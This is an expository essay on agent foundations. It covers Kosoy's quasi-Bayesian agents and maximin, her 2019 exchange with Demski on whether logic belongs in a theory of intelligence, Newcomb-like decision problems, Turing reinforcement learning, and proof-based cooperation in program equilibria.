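A reader objected that the bonus seems to make Kosoy's agent solve a different problem from the one Omega set. In Newcomb's problem, an agent that takes one box after Omega has predicted two gets nothing, but Kosoy's agent believes it would get an enormous reward.

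Kosoy replied that one should judge the agent from outside. In a repeated Newcomb-like problem, it learns to collect the highest reward available against an accurate predictor, so it behaves rationally however it represents the world. She also rejected the assumption that there is a correct answer to what would have happened if a perfect predictor had been wrong, because from a third person's standpoint the question is about an event of probability 0. Other researchers had tried to start from an objective description of the world and find everything in it that is "logically correlated" with the agent, but she pointed out that nobody had found a rigorous definition that handles all the standard problems.

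The reader was willing to accept this, and suggested another way to picture the bonus, as a payment of a billion dollars from a third person to anyone who proves Omega wrong, with Omega's original rewards unchanged. A maximin agent then takes one box without any unusual beliefs. This shows that the trick is consistent, but such a person is not part of Newcomb's problem either.

Kosoy's reply is convincing if the agent is judged by its performance, because the false belief concerns an outcome the agent never sees. If Omega turned out to be a poor predictor, the agent would sometimes take one box, find it empty and receive no bonus. It would then learn that its model was wrong and rely on other models in its prior. But the reply doesn't satisfy someone who wants a theory to explain what an untaken action would have led to, because the bonus produces the right choice without explaining that.

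### Whether to plan for the worst

Maximin can seem unreasonably pessimistic. If 60 per cent of the odd bits in a sequence are 1s, an even-money bet that an odd bit is 1 gains 20 cents per dollar on average. A maximin agent whose only model concerns the even bits declines this bet. If its prior also contained a model in which at least 55 per cent of odd bits are 1s, it would eventually learn to rely on that model and take the bet. Kosoy's defence is that the environment may be too complicated to understand in full, and maximin gives an agent a guarantee for each property it does understand.

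She also argues that maximin is more general than it looks. Suppose we want a patient agent to earn at least f(μ) in each environment μ:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi_\gamma}[U(\gamma)] \ge f(\mu)$$

The discount factor γ measures how much the agent cares about later rewards, and π_γ is its policy for that γ. If f(μ) is the reward that some fixed policy would earn in μ, the agent must do at least as well as that policy. If f(μ) is the best possible reward minus an allowance, the requirement limits regret, so the rule Kosoy first preferred is a special case. She shows that a slightly generalised form of incomplete model, with maximin as the decision rule, can express any requirement of this kind.

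This defends maximin as a way of stating guarantees, but it doesn't show that a rational agent must prefer the policy with the best worst case. The usual axioms of expected utility are meant to show that a rational agent must maximise expected utility. Kosoy thought a comparable argument for maximin might exist but did not claim to have one.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) uses a similar rule to make an agent cautious. The agent maximises its worst-case expected reward over a set of world-models, and a single parameter controls the size of the set and therefore the agent's pessimism. The aim is to avoid kinds of failure that nobody has thought to list. A quasi-Bayesian agent has no such parameter, since its caution depends on how much its models leave unspecified.

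### Coins that Omega cannot see

The mugging calculation assumes that the agent cannot toss a coin that is hidden from Omega. If it could, Murphy could no longer avoid wrong guesses. By arithmetic from the same rewards, an agent that paid with probability 0.75 would expect about 0.71 per round whichever way Murphy guessed, well above 0.45. But that figure includes bonuses that no real Omega pays, so the agent would be planning around rewards it would never receive. These bonuses make up about a third of the figure if Murphy guesses "pay", and all of it if Murphy guesses "refuse".

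In Kosoy's solution, Omega predicts probabilities, and a statistical test checks whether they are accurate. For example, a gambler in Newcomb's problem could bet every round that the agent will take one box. If Omega gives this a probability of p, the gambler wins 1/p − 1 dollars when the agent takes one box and loses a dollar when it takes both. The bet is fair if p is correct, so the gambler's winnings should stay bounded against an accurate Omega.

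Nobody knows the bound in advance, so the prior contains a series of models in which the gambler's total winnings never exceed $1, $2, $3 and so on. Suppose the agent always takes one box and Omega keeps giving this a probability of 0.5. The gambler then wins a dollar every round, so with a limit of $100 this can continue for at most 100 rounds. Under any of these models, Omega's probability must therefore approach 1 fast enough to keep the winnings within the limit, and a patient agent that takes one box gets $1,000,000 in nearly every round. Kosoy sketched this solution in a few sentences and suggested that it carries over to other problems of the same type. The solution is much less developed than the forecasting theorem.

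### How much the framework rules out

The framework can express almost any requirement, so it does not determine which ones to impose. Kosoy raised this drawback, writing that "the more general a framework the less information it contains". By changing what the agent receives when Murphy guesses its policy wrongly, she could even express requirements about the policy itself, such as "no change of this particular kind would improve it", or exclude policies that take too long to compute.

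She regarded quasi-Bayesian agents as a starting point that provides the language for stating what an agent should achieve. She expected the useful constraints to come from theorems about which collections of incomplete models an agent can learn, and how much data and computing time it needs. She also conjectured that an ideal rational agent would be quasi-Bayesian, with a prior broad enough to count as universal in some suitable sense.

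Quasi-Bayesianism should be judged partly by whether those theorems were proved. In 2019 Kosoy had a proved result about forecasting, a more limited one about action, and worked examples for Omega. Later work on its successor, infra-Bayesianism, supplied more of the mathematics. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) develops a theory of regret for models in which each decision leads to a convex set of outcome distributions and an opponent chooses among them.

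## The 2019 exchange between Demski and Kosoy

Kosoy's work on incomplete models up to September 2019 did not rely on formal logic. Demski doubted that a theory of intelligence could leave logic out. In an online discussion group, Kosoy had told him that a hypothesis ultimately has to be about what the agent perceives, so it can be judged by its predictions alone. Demski continued the conversation in an essay published on 13 September, which he began by asking why an agent should judge hypotheses by their predictions. Kosoy replied in the comments.

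### Reward, prediction and logic

The agent's ultimate goal is reward, and a model-free learner could learn from reward alone by trying a set of strategies and favouring those with the highest average reward.

Demski thinks this leaves something out, because an agent can learn a great deal by watching before it acts. But he acknowledges that a strategy may contain its own predictor, so a model-free learner with a rich enough set of strategies could also learn by watching. In that case, building in prediction would only give the agent a better prior over strategies. Demski suspects that the usual regret bounds can't express any further advantage of prediction. If so, he considers that a weakness of the bounds, because predicting the world seems to him a significant part of intelligence.

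He explains the value of prediction as practice for earning reward. Earning reward is the task that matters, but an agent may get little feedback on it. Prediction is a very different task with much more feedback, and skill at it somehow carries over. For example, someone who has spent years as a passenger has had thousands of chances to guess how a car will brake or turn before ever driving one. On his account, prediction matters most while the agent is still working out what is going on, and much less once it has a good strategy.

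The third task is logic. An agent can set itself puzzles, work out the answers and keep the ways of reasoning that did well, which takes computing time but no new observations. Demski wouldn't limit the puzzles to computations that are sure to finish, because any such limit might exclude something useful. He would also allow loosely defined scenarios closer to everyday life. He concludes that learning from reasoning belongs in a theory of intelligence for the same reason that learning from prediction does.

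Demski's main example is chess. If an agent plays well soon after learning the rules, it can't have learned from long experience of the game, so he suspects that it plays through imaginary games. Once it understands the rules, its progress should depend much more on how long it has to think than on how many real games it has played.

A smaller game shows how this can work. Two players take turns to remove one, two or three counters from a heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. An agent that knows the rules can work upwards from small heaps. Facing 1, 2 or 3 counters, it wins at once. Facing 4, it loses to good play, since any move leaves its opponent with 1, 2 or 3. Facing 5, 6 or 7, it can win by leaving its opponent with 4. Continuing this way, it finds that every multiple of 4 is a losing heap. It therefore knows, before it has ever played, that it should take one counter from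 a heap of 21.

Demski acknowledges that much of his argument is intuition. He offers no precise conjecture. He doesn't mean success on the first try as a formal requirement, since no learner can expect everything to work the first time. He expects practice at reasoning to improve an agent's rewards, but he doesn't derive this, and he allows that the benefit might again amount to a better prior over strategies.

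Even if the benefit is real, these games give little support to the claim that advanced agents have logic inside them. A short program can fill in the table of winning and losing heaps without storing a sentence or a proof. The games do support a weak form of respecting logic, because the practice is useless unless the agent acts on an answer once it has computed it. Andrew Critch, who developed logical induction with Garrabrant and colleagues, made a related point in seminar slides from 2016. He said that a good bettor doesn't need the rules of deduction built in, but must learn to "mimic" whichever rules settle its bets. The chess example supports including computation in the theory, but Demski would need a further argument to include sentences that no computation settles.

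### What the puzzles are supposed to achieve

Kosoy thought Demski was asking what happens inside an agent's algorithm. She preferred to ask which *desiderata* it satisfies, meaning the properties one would want a good agent to have. She argued that people can only speculate about how advanced agents will work, but should be able to explain what an intelligent agent is, because something made them want to study such agents in the first place. She did not directly care whether an agent is model-based or model-free.

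The desideratum Kosoy uses most is a regret bound, which refers only to reward. By Demski's reasoning, this should lead to model-free learning, but the algorithms Kosoy uses to prove her bounds are model-based. They use *posterior sampling*, in which the agent draws one environment at random from its current posterior, follows the best policy for that environment for a while, updates on what it sees, and draws again.

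Suppose one of two levers pays 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent, and the agent thinks each is equally likely to be the better one. It draws the hypothesis "left is better" at random, pulls the left lever and gets a reward. The odds on that hypothesis rise from 1:1 to 8:5, so the agent will draw it again next time with probability 8/13, or about 62 per cent. Its chance of pulling the worse lever always equals the probability it gives to the wrong hypothesis, which tends to zero as evidence accumulates.

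A proof therefore justifies the role of prediction in Kosoy's theory. It shows that an agent with good predictions can achieve low regret, but not that an agent with low regret has to predict, since a model-free learner might meet the same bound. This reply doesn't resolve Demski's complaint that regret bounds give no special credit to prediction, though Kosoy could fairly say that she never wanted to give it special credit.

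Kosoy asked for the same kind of proof for logic. She did not think agents that make up mathematical puzzles were necessarily a bad idea, but she said Demski had to specify what advantage the puzzles confer. An agent may consider any program, including one that never halts, but it will run each for only a limited time. Kosoy did not believe that proving theorems about the programs it cannot finish running would give any practical benefit that a simpler approach without logic couldn't, though someone might argue that the agent needs logic for this. She knew of natural models in which better prediction leads to higher reward but of none in which logic does, and she said she would be very interested to be proved wrong.

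She also rejected a contrast that Demski drew in his essay between learning-theoretic agents and agents that learn from logic. In his contrast, the first kind needs several real attempts at a task, while the second has already made many attempts in thought before its first real one. Kosoy replied that learning-theoretic agents are not a separate class, because agents just have good or bad properties, and that if learning theory proves a property impossible, no agent has it, however it reasons.

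Kosoy is right about this, but such a proof depends on what the agent is assumed to know. An agent that already knows the rules of the counter game can be sure of a good first move, but no agent can be sure of one if the rules could be anything. Demski could still make the point by asking for bounds that count observations and computing time separately.

Demski and Kosoy had both learned from logical induction. Kosoy said it had helped move her from a purely Bayesian view towards incomplete models, but she didn't think logic was the important part. Her own forecasting theorem is good evidence for this, because it applies Garrabrant and colleagues' betting argument to sequences that need not involve logic. She wasn't sure how much even the forecasting method mattered, since an agent that acts can simply use maximin.

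### Two uses for a regret bound

Demski answered that he had been talking about desiderata all along, though he admitted they were not very concrete. He is more likely to start from a specific case than to observe that people reason with logic and look for a criterion to match. One such case is two agents who know each other's source code, for whom a single game is much like a repeated one. He had developed this idea a year earlier in *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018).

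Demski then suggested a different account of the disagreement. Kosoy seemed to have a fairly settled notion of regret and to want algorithms that keep it low, while Demski was unsure which notion was relevant and wanted one that captured a phenomenon he was trying to understand. For example, people can estimate how likely an unproven sentence of arithmetic is to be true. Logical induction gives a standard for doing this well, and Demski thought it had greatly improved his understanding of mathematical conjecture. But nobody could run the algorithm in practice, so people must be doing something else, which still had to be explained.

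Kosoy didn't accept the contrast. She said she did both, and that refining the regret criterion to capture subtler kinds of good performance was an important part of her work.

Demski also pointed out that Kosoy has to introduce models before she can define good performance, because Bayesian regret averages over a prior. He has to introduce logic in the same way to define the kinds of regret that interest him. The parallel is fair, but it shows only that logic may appear in a definition, not that an agent with low regret in the new sense would get more reward.

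Demski had a better reply to the point about programs that take too long to run. He proposed that the agent try out ways of reasoning on programs it can run, learn which of them work, and apply those to harder cases, rather than use proofs to find out what the programs do. Similarly, someone might practise guessing whether six-digit numbers have a large prime factor, check the guesses, and use the same habits on numbers too long to factor. This would sometimes help with the outside world. Kosoy agreed that the idea had merit, but she thought Turing reinforcement learning, her sketch of a learner with a computer attached, could handle it, and saw no need to study it with formal logic.

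The two also discussed agents that get no feedback about reward. Demski had written that such an agent can judge hypotheses only by their predictions, which would be dire for learning theory. Kosoy replied that she had already formalised a version in which the agent can learn its reward, but not always and not for free. She added that one could even allow for rewards that nobody observes, by measuring an AI system's regret against an ideal agent that has all of the user's knowledge. Demski withdrew the remark about learning theory in general but maintained it for reinforcement learning.

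By this stage the disagreement was partly about what a theory of agents is for. A theory that has to explain how a mathematician judges a conjecture must include logic almost by definition, because conjectures are sentences and proofs settle them. Logic needs a further justification if the theory only has to explain how an agent gets reward. Demski agreed that it was important whether logical induction helps an agent get more reward, and he never claimed to have shown that it does. But he thought this was a separate question from whether logical induction tells us anything about intelligence.

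### Repeating the problem

The second half of Demski's essay responds to a comment Kosoy made on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). She called most work on decision theory confused, both at MIRI and in academic philosophy. This work takes a model of the world as given, usually a network of causes and effects, and asks how to choose an action from it. Kosoy argued that learning a model and deciding with it can't be separated, because a type of model has meaning only together with a method for learning models of that type.

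In Newcomb's problem, for instance, the agent is certain that Omega predicts well, with no explanation of how it learned this. A realistic agent would have learned it over time, so Kosoy considers a repeated version. Any reinforcement learner will learn to take one box, because doing so earns more money. It will come to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there, which is physically false but describes the agent's observations well.

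Chris Leong, another commenter, objected that one can use a model that separates learning from deciding without believing that they really are separate. One can likewise use calculus to find a sphere's volume without believing that space is infinitely divisible. But we can check the volume by filling the sphere with water, whereas it is much less clear how to check a claim about what would have happened if the agent had chosen differently. Watching how learners fare is one of the few checks available.

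Finnveden thought that model-free learners end up following evidential decision theory in most or all situations. This helps them in Newcomb's problem but hurts them in *XOR blackmail*. In that problem, a blackmailer who can predict the future writes to a homeowner demanding $1,000, but only if either the house has termites or the owner would pay, but not both. Suppose termites do $1,000,000 of damage and turn up 1 per cent of the time. An owner who gets the letter and reasons evidentially will pay, because people who get a letter and pay never have termites.

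| | When the letter arrives | Average cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Owner who refuses | Only with termites (1% of rounds) | $10,000 |
| Owner who pays | Only without termites (99% of rounds) | $10,990 |

Paying does nothing to keep termites away. It only changes when the letters come.

Kosoy's solution uses two incomplete models. One states that termites turn up 1 per cent of the time, whatever the letters and payments. Under this model an owner who always refuses is guaranteed an average loss of no more than $10,000. The other model states that termites never follow a payment, which fits everything the owner will ever see. But it leaves open whether a letter will arrive, so Murphy can withhold the letters and send termites every time, and the model guarantees nothing better than a loss of $1,000,000. If the first model is in a prior that the agent can learn safely, its average loss must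 fall to $10,000 or less. To achieve that it has to refuse. (The dollar amounts are illustrative, while the argument about the two models is Kosoy's.)

Counterfactual mugging is harder to learn. Whether Omega gives the prize on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails, and Kosoy found it unclear how any agent could discover this from experience. If the agent can bind itself in advance, it can observe how Omega treats different commitments, and incomplete models work again. Demski worried that a learner would commit itself to something stupid before it knew much about the world. Kosoy answered that commitments would have to expire after a finite time. She also wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent should be able to solve this problem.

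Repeating a problem can also lead to different answers, depending on which parts are repeated. In the 2024 essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, Demski describes an Omega that asks for money, then returns a week later to ask again, explaining that it is still using the same coin toss. An agent that sticks to its original 50/50 probabilities pays every week. An agent that learns from results would lose its payment each week, never see a prize, and learn to refuse. The same learner would learn to pay if Omega tossed the coin again each week and could see the learner's commitments.

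Unlike tossing a coin again, computing the same digit of π again gives no new data. One can only move on to other digits, which means deciding that problems about different digits are instances of the same problem. Kosoy's method requires someone to decide this before learning can start.

Kosoy said she didn't know how to handle problems in which agents should cooperate because they reason alike. The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Demski wanted agents that run the same algorithm to reach outcomes where nobody can gain without someone else losing. Kosoy at first thought it more reasonable to expect a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing strategy alone. She later moved towards his view because she had noticed that when patient players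 react only to each other's last move, mutual cooperation seems to be the only equilibrium of a certain stable type, although she hadn't yet proved this rigorously.

### An agent that isn't told the sequence

Demski agreed with much of Kosoy's case for repetition. He accepted that one cannot expect a learner to do well in any particular instance, but can ask it to do well eventually over a sequence. He did not want designers to have to put an agent through the problem many times, and he adopted a criterion that Jack Gallagher had suggested: theorists should treat a decision problem as a sequence, but the algorithm that decides one instance should not depend on what the whole sequence is.

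For example, a theorist might test the chess player on a long series of games, but the player should work out for itself that imaginary games are relevant, without a designer arranging them into training. Kosoy objected that the agent needs some training sequence, because otherwise it would never learn the rules of chess. Demski replied that the agent does have one, and that its experience is enough to learn the rules, perhaps indirectly and without playing, but not enough to learn to play well.

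Gallagher had raised the criterion while discussing an attempt to build a decision theory on logical induction. *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) had described two difficulties with that project. An agent has to reason sensibly about actions it won't take, and it needs a way to be *updateless* about mathematics, meaning it follows the policy that looked best before it computed the relevant fact.

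*Asymptotic decision theory* was the first major proposal to treat decision problems as sequences. As *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* explains, the agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each of which specifies the payoff of every possible policy. The agent uses a logical inductor to discard hypotheses that are wrong about its own payoff. From the rest, it picks the one that predicts the highest payoff and does whatever is best if that hypothesis is true. If it doesn't receive the predicted payoff, it discards the hypothesis in later rounds.

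This optimism works only if the list of hypotheses is finite. Suppose the list contained, for every n, the hypothesis that a button gives n electric shocks and then pays out forever. The agent would keep pressing the button and getting shocks, because after any number of shocks some hypothesis would still predict that the payouts were about to start.

The original theorem about the method, that an agent of this kind does at least as well as every strategy on its list, also turned out to be wrong. A counterexample is a game in which the agent earns 1 when it makes the same move as an opponent who chooses with the same probabilities as the agent. "Always left" and "always right" each earn 1, so the original method could settle on an even mixture of the two, which earns only 1/2. The write-up left a revised version of the theorem as an open conjecture, and *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* proves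 it with a stricter test for hypotheses and some extra conditions.

In counterlogical mugging, an agent using asymptotic decision theory does not pay. It estimates the payoff of the present instance as well as it can, so once the inductor has learned the digit, paying gains it nothing.

Demski devised *averaging decision theory* to get round this, and describes it in *An approach to logically updateless decisions*. The agent compares strategies by how well they would have done on average so far:

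$$\bar U^{B}_{n} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} U^{B}_i$$

where U_i^B is the payoff that strategy B would have earned on problem i. Before each new problem, the agent looks at these averages for a finite list of strategies. It changes strategy only if another one's average is better by more than a small margin ε.

Suppose Omega asks for $100 if a digit is odd, and pays $10,000 if it is even to agents that would have paid. Over many digits, half of them odd, paying averages (10,000 − 100)/2 = $4,950 and refusing averages nothing. The agent therefore pays, even when it has computed the digit and knows it won't get the prize this time. One reader suggested that averaging introduces artificial logical uncertainty. Demski could see it that way, and compared it to pretending not to know which problem in the sequence one is facing.

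Demski proves that the agent's average payoff is eventually within ε of the best strategy's, as long as each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade. Once every average stays within ε/2 of its limit, the agent can switch only to a strategy with a strictly higher limit. The list of strategies is finite, so the switching must stop, and then no other strategy can have a limit more than ε above that of the one the agent has kept. The guarantee fails if a single early mistake can do permanent damage, much as ordinary regret bounds fail in environments with traps.

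The proof assumes a correct account of what each strategy would have earned, which was the first of Garrabrant's difficulties. The method also needs someone to supply the sequence. If the sequence contains only the rounds in which Omega asks for money, paying loses $100 on average, so the agent refuses. Gallagher considered supplying the sequence cheating, because whoever chooses it is already telling the agent how to interpret its situation. Demski agreed and added that the method leaves the hard part to the human trainers.

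But Gallagher's criterion is also incomplete. A single instance in which the digit is odd and Omega asks for $100 belongs both to the sequence of all digits, where the best policy is to pay, and to the sequence of odd digits, where the best policy is to refuse. An agent that doesn't know which sequence the theorist has in mind will act the same way in both cases, so it can't follow the best policy for both.

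Pure prediction doesn't have this difficulty. *Subsequence induction draft* describes a predictor that does nearly as well as any fast program on every part of a sequence that a program can quickly pick out. Forecasting the odd digits well doesn't worsen the forecasts for all digits, because each digit is the same whichever sequence it is counted in. The best action does depend on the sequence, so the agent needs some way to determine which imagined cases should count. Demski himself compares the sequence to a prior.

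This is the best support in the exchange for including logic in the theory, because some of the relevant cases give a digit a value it could not have had. But the support is weaker than it looks, because Kosoy's agent also needs a prior. If that prior contains a model in which the digits behave like coin tosses, the agent already treats different digits as instances of one problem.

### A predictor slower than the agent

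Demski and Kosoy tested their views on a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent has much more computing power than the predictor. The agent may work out what the predictor will do, treat the contents of the box as fixed, and take both boxes. According to the write-up on asymptotic decision theory, a standard decision method based on logical induction makes this mistake. It ends up with $1,000 a round, while asymptotic decision theory can learn to take one box.

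Kosoy's answer depended on how the predictor works. If it learns from the agent's past choices, it is simple enough to be among the agent's hypotheses, so the agent will find out that taking one box for long enough gets the box filled. If the predictor only studies the agent's code, the agent will take both boxes.

Demski then supposed that the agent cares very little about later rounds. If the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, taking both boxes gains $1,000 now and costs $1,000,000 next time. That is worthwhile only if the agent's discount factor γ is below 0.001. Kosoy accepted that such an agent would take both boxes and said that it should, because it does better that way by its own standards. She is mainly interested in patient agents, since an impatient one has no time to learn.

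Demski thought the agent was still making a mistake. If the predictor had been able to study the agent beforehand, an agent that predictably takes one box would find a million dollars in the first round. He imagined an agent that spends part of its thinking time practising on small random problems of the same kind. It could discover that it is sometimes better to decide early, while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Kosoy asked how the agent would know that the predictor gets the first round right. The agent would have to learn this, perhaps by meeting many predictors one after another, and would then face a repeated problem again.

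Kosoy also doubted that the purely logical version was a fair test. She had once joked about a "predictor" made of a single line of code that always defects, labelled with the claim that it defects only because it knows the agent will. If a predictor is weak enough, the agent is right to ignore it. Demski agreed, and was willing to drop the purely logical cases as requirements in favour of versions with learning. Kosoy found the idea of deciding early fairly reasonable and worked out how her own kind of learner might do it.

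### The theorem that was missing

After these concessions, Demski and Kosoy disagreed less than the original question suggests. Both wanted to use learning theory to judge decision methods, and both thought an agent could gain from practising on computations. They still disagreed partly because they used the word "logic" differently. Demski often meant any learning from thought alone, such as playing imaginary chess games. Kosoy usually meant formal proof, so she could accept most of his examples and still reject his conclusion.

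A theorem could have settled the first of these meanings. In some environments, such as chess, an agent can learn the rules from few observations but needs a lot of computing to find a good policy. Demski's intuition becomes precise if, in a broad class of such environments, some agent's regret falls towards zero as computing time grows while the number of observations stays fixed. Kosoy sketched a requirement like this during the exchange but gave no proof.

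That result would justify learning from computation but would not add to the case for formal logic. Justifying logic by Kosoy's standard would require comparing two agents with the same n and T, one that learns only from the output of programs it has run and one that also has a built-in understanding of proofs. If the second had much lower regret across a natural class of environments, Demski would have his link between logic and reward. There is some reason to expect a small difference, because a proof checker is itself a program. The first agent could run one, notice that the statements the checker accepts about other programs keep turning out true, and come to rely on it. In 2019, neither Demski nor Kosoy had worked out how long that would take or how much the agent would lose in the meantime.

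## Running programs instead of proving theorems

In September 2019, replying to Demski, Kosoy sketched a kind of agent that could learn from computations without proving anything about them. She called the idea Turing reinforcement learning (TRL) and described it as half-baked. A TRL agent is a reinforcement learner connected to a computer. Besides acting in the world, it can run any program on the computer for a while and read the output. Kosoy calls the learner the *core* and the computer the *envelope*.

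### A learner with a computer attached

The agent's prior covers computations as well as the outside world. It includes the assumption that computations give consistent answers, so a program that output 1 yesterday will output 1 if the agent runs it tomorrow. Kosoy would let designers build in more knowledge of how programs work, which would bring the agent closer to logic. But she doubted that any remotely practical agent could start with anything as strong as the ability to prove theorems about programs in Peano arithmetic.

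A hypothesis can then describe part of the world by naming a program. For example, "The tides in this harbour follow the output of program P" is an incomplete model because it doesn't describe the ships or the weather. The agent can consider this hypothesis before running P.

Kosoy expected this to make better use of computing power. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a hypothesis is either in the prior or not, so the designer decides in advance what the agent will compute. A TRL agent decides which programs to run and when. If running a program takes a minute and adds 20 cents to the value of a bet, but the agent would miss another bet worth 30 cents in the meantime, it should bet now and run the program when nothing else is going on.

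Experiments on a computer are also safer than experiments in the world. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023), a survey of her research programme, points out that running most programs does no lasting harm. An agent can therefore explore computations even if its environment is full of traps. (There are exceptions, such as a program that exploits a flaw in the hardware.) By then Kosoy had renamed TRL agents *metacognitive agents*, because "reinforcement learning" usually implies that there are no traps.

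Computer scientists already know how to learn some very simple programs efficiently by running them. A *finite automaton* reads a string one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed number of states. For example, three states are enough to track whether the number of 1s so far is divisible by 3. Suppose a learner can run an unknown automaton on any string, and can also propose an automaton and receive a counterexample if the proposal is wrong. Known algorithms then find a correct automaton using a number of queries polynomial in the number of states. Although a computer doesn't supply counterexamples on request, an agent that has to predict a series of outputs can use its current guess until a prediction fails, then treat the failure as a counterexample. The total number of mistakes is therefore polynomial too. Kosoy proposes this as a starting point for metacognitive agents, though programs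 in general are far harder to learn than automata.

### A slow program and a fast one

Kosoy illustrated TRL with two programs that always give the same output. P₁ is short but slow, and P₂ is long but fast. She left both programs abstract, but a board game with made-up numbers can serve as an example.

Suppose a screen shows one of 1,024 game positions each round, and the agent has one second to bet on whether the player to move can force a win. Nobody has told the agent what determines which bets win. Program P₁ searches every line of play. It is 100 bits long and takes a minute to evaluate a position. Program P₂ looks up the position in a table of all 1,024 answers, so it is about 1,024 bits long but responds at once. Hypothesis H₁ is that P₁ determines which bets win, and H₂ is that P₂ does.

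H₁ is easy to learn. If a hypothesis of k bits has a prior probability of about 2⁻ᵏ, the agent needs roughly k rounds to identify it, since each result eliminates about half of the remaining wrong hypotheses. About 100 rounds are enough. The agent can test H₁ after the betting has closed by running P₁ on the positions it has seen. But knowing H₁ doesn't help it bet, because P₁ takes a minute to run and the agent has only a second to place its bet.

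H₂ would let the agent bet well, but H₂ is hard to learn from the bets because the agent would have to see every position at least once to fill in the table. If the positions appear at random, this takes about 7,700 rounds on average.

Let M be the hypothesis that P₁ and P₂ are equal. M is about as complex as H₂, because stating it requires writing out the table, but the agent can learn M without placing any bets, by running P₁ on all 1,024 positions in its spare time. This takes about 17 hours. H₁ and M imply H₂, so after about 100 rounds and this computation, the agent can bet correctly on every position, including those it has never seen on the screen.

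This is very close to what Demski wanted from his chess player.

The agent in this example shows that the programs are equal by checking every case. If there were infinitely many positions, it could only check some of them, and two programs can agree on a million inputs and differ on the next. A proof of equality would rule out any such difference. A TRL agent would instead keep M as a hypothesis and rely on it until it failed, then drop it. Any regret bound for the agent would have to allow for the losses from such failures.

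### Paying for mathematics with computing time

Kosoy drew a general requirement from the example. If any hypothesis H about the world and any purely mathematical hypothesis M are both true, the agent should learn to exploit them together, given enough observations for the complexity of H and enough computations for the complexity of M.

An agent without a computer would have to learn the combination from observations alone. If the prior treats H and M as independent, the complexity of the combination is

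$$\log_2\frac{1}{P(H)\,P(M)} = \log_2\frac{1}{P(H)} + \log_2\frac{1}{P(M)}$$

In the board game, the first term on the right is about 100 bits and the second about 1,024. Kosoy requires that only the first term determine how much experience the agent needs in the world. The agent should be able to handle the second by using more computing time.

A proof would supply the link between thought and reward that Demski lacked, but in 2019 Kosoy said she hadn't worked out the details. In a later review of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she wrote that metacognitive agents seemed increasingly important but that an in-depth analysis was "still pending". Her later work on beliefs about computations develops the definitions further, but no proof of the 2019 requirement seems to have been published.

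One difficulty is that an agent that may run any program has countless programs to choose from, and most of them would teach it nothing useful. The board game calculation assumes that the agent uses its 17 spare hours to run P₁ on the remaining positions. A proof would have to show that the agent finds such useful computations without wasting too much time.

Kosoy sees this freedom to choose as an advantage over logical induction. A logical inductor receives theorems in a fixed order, which she expects to be "astronomically inefficient", and its guarantees are about the accuracy of its beliefs. A metacognitive agent would choose its own computations and have guarantees about achieving goals. However, logical induction has an algorithm and a long list of theorems about it, while TRL had neither when Kosoy proposed it.

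TRL also affects how Kosoy's agents deal with Omega. In counterlogical mugging, an agent with a computer might calculate the digit of π before deciding whether to pay. Kosoy handles this with a hypothesis in which one coin toss determines both the output of the digit program and whether Omega asks for money. Running the program is then like peeking at the coin. The core chooses its whole policy beforehand, including what to do after peeking, so it still pays and averages 0.45 per round. The point at which the agent commits therefore depends on how much the core can compute without the envelope. Kosoy expected the same arrangement to work against a predictor slower than the agent, because the agent could learn whether it earns more by predicting or by being predictable.

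Two machine learning systems provide some evidence for Demski's claim that agents gain from problems they invent. In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Zhao and colleagues had a language model write small programming puzzles and then solve them by finding a program's output, an input that produces a given output, or a program that fits a set of examples. A Python interpreter checks the puzzles and answers by running code, and the model gets the most reward for writing puzzles that it solves rarely but not never. Without proofs or any puzzles from people, a coding model with 7 billion parameters improved by an average of 10.2 percentage points on tests of coding and mathematics. Its mathematics scores rose by 15.2 points, although it had practised only on code. AlphaProof, which Hubert and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*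 (2025), learns to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. It trained on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean, and for the hardest problems it also practises on variants that it generates. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad it solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest, after days of computing. Both systems improved without new observations of the world, as Demski would expect. But both started from models trained on human writing, and their scores count solved problems, so they don't show how much this kind of practice would help an agent get reward in an unfamiliar environment.

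### Programs that read each other

One problem seemed to need proofs more than most. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player submits a program, and each program reads the other's source code before choosing whether to cooperate. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with the first program's payoff first:

| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| First cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
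| First defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Unlike a player in the ordinary game, a player who submits a program has to consider how the other program will respond to it. Moshe Tennenholtz called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player can gain by changing their own program.

The simplest cooperative equilibrium uses a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies get 2 each, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) points out that this equilibrium is fragile. If one player adds a comment to the code, both programs defect, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does.

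It would be better for a program to respond to what the other program does than to how its code is written. The obvious way to do this is to run the other program and copy its choice, but if both programs do this, each run starts another and neither finishes. A program that could reason about the other without running it would avoid this regress.

### Cooperation by proof

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bárász and colleagues, 2014), which came out of a MIRI workshop, studies programs that do this by searching for proofs. The simplest, *FairBot*, cooperates if it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects.

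Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots will cooperate with each other. The theorem says that a system able to prove "if P is provable, then P" can also prove P. Without it, mutual defection would look just as consistent as mutual cooperation, because both FairBots cooperate if each finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both defect if neither finds one.

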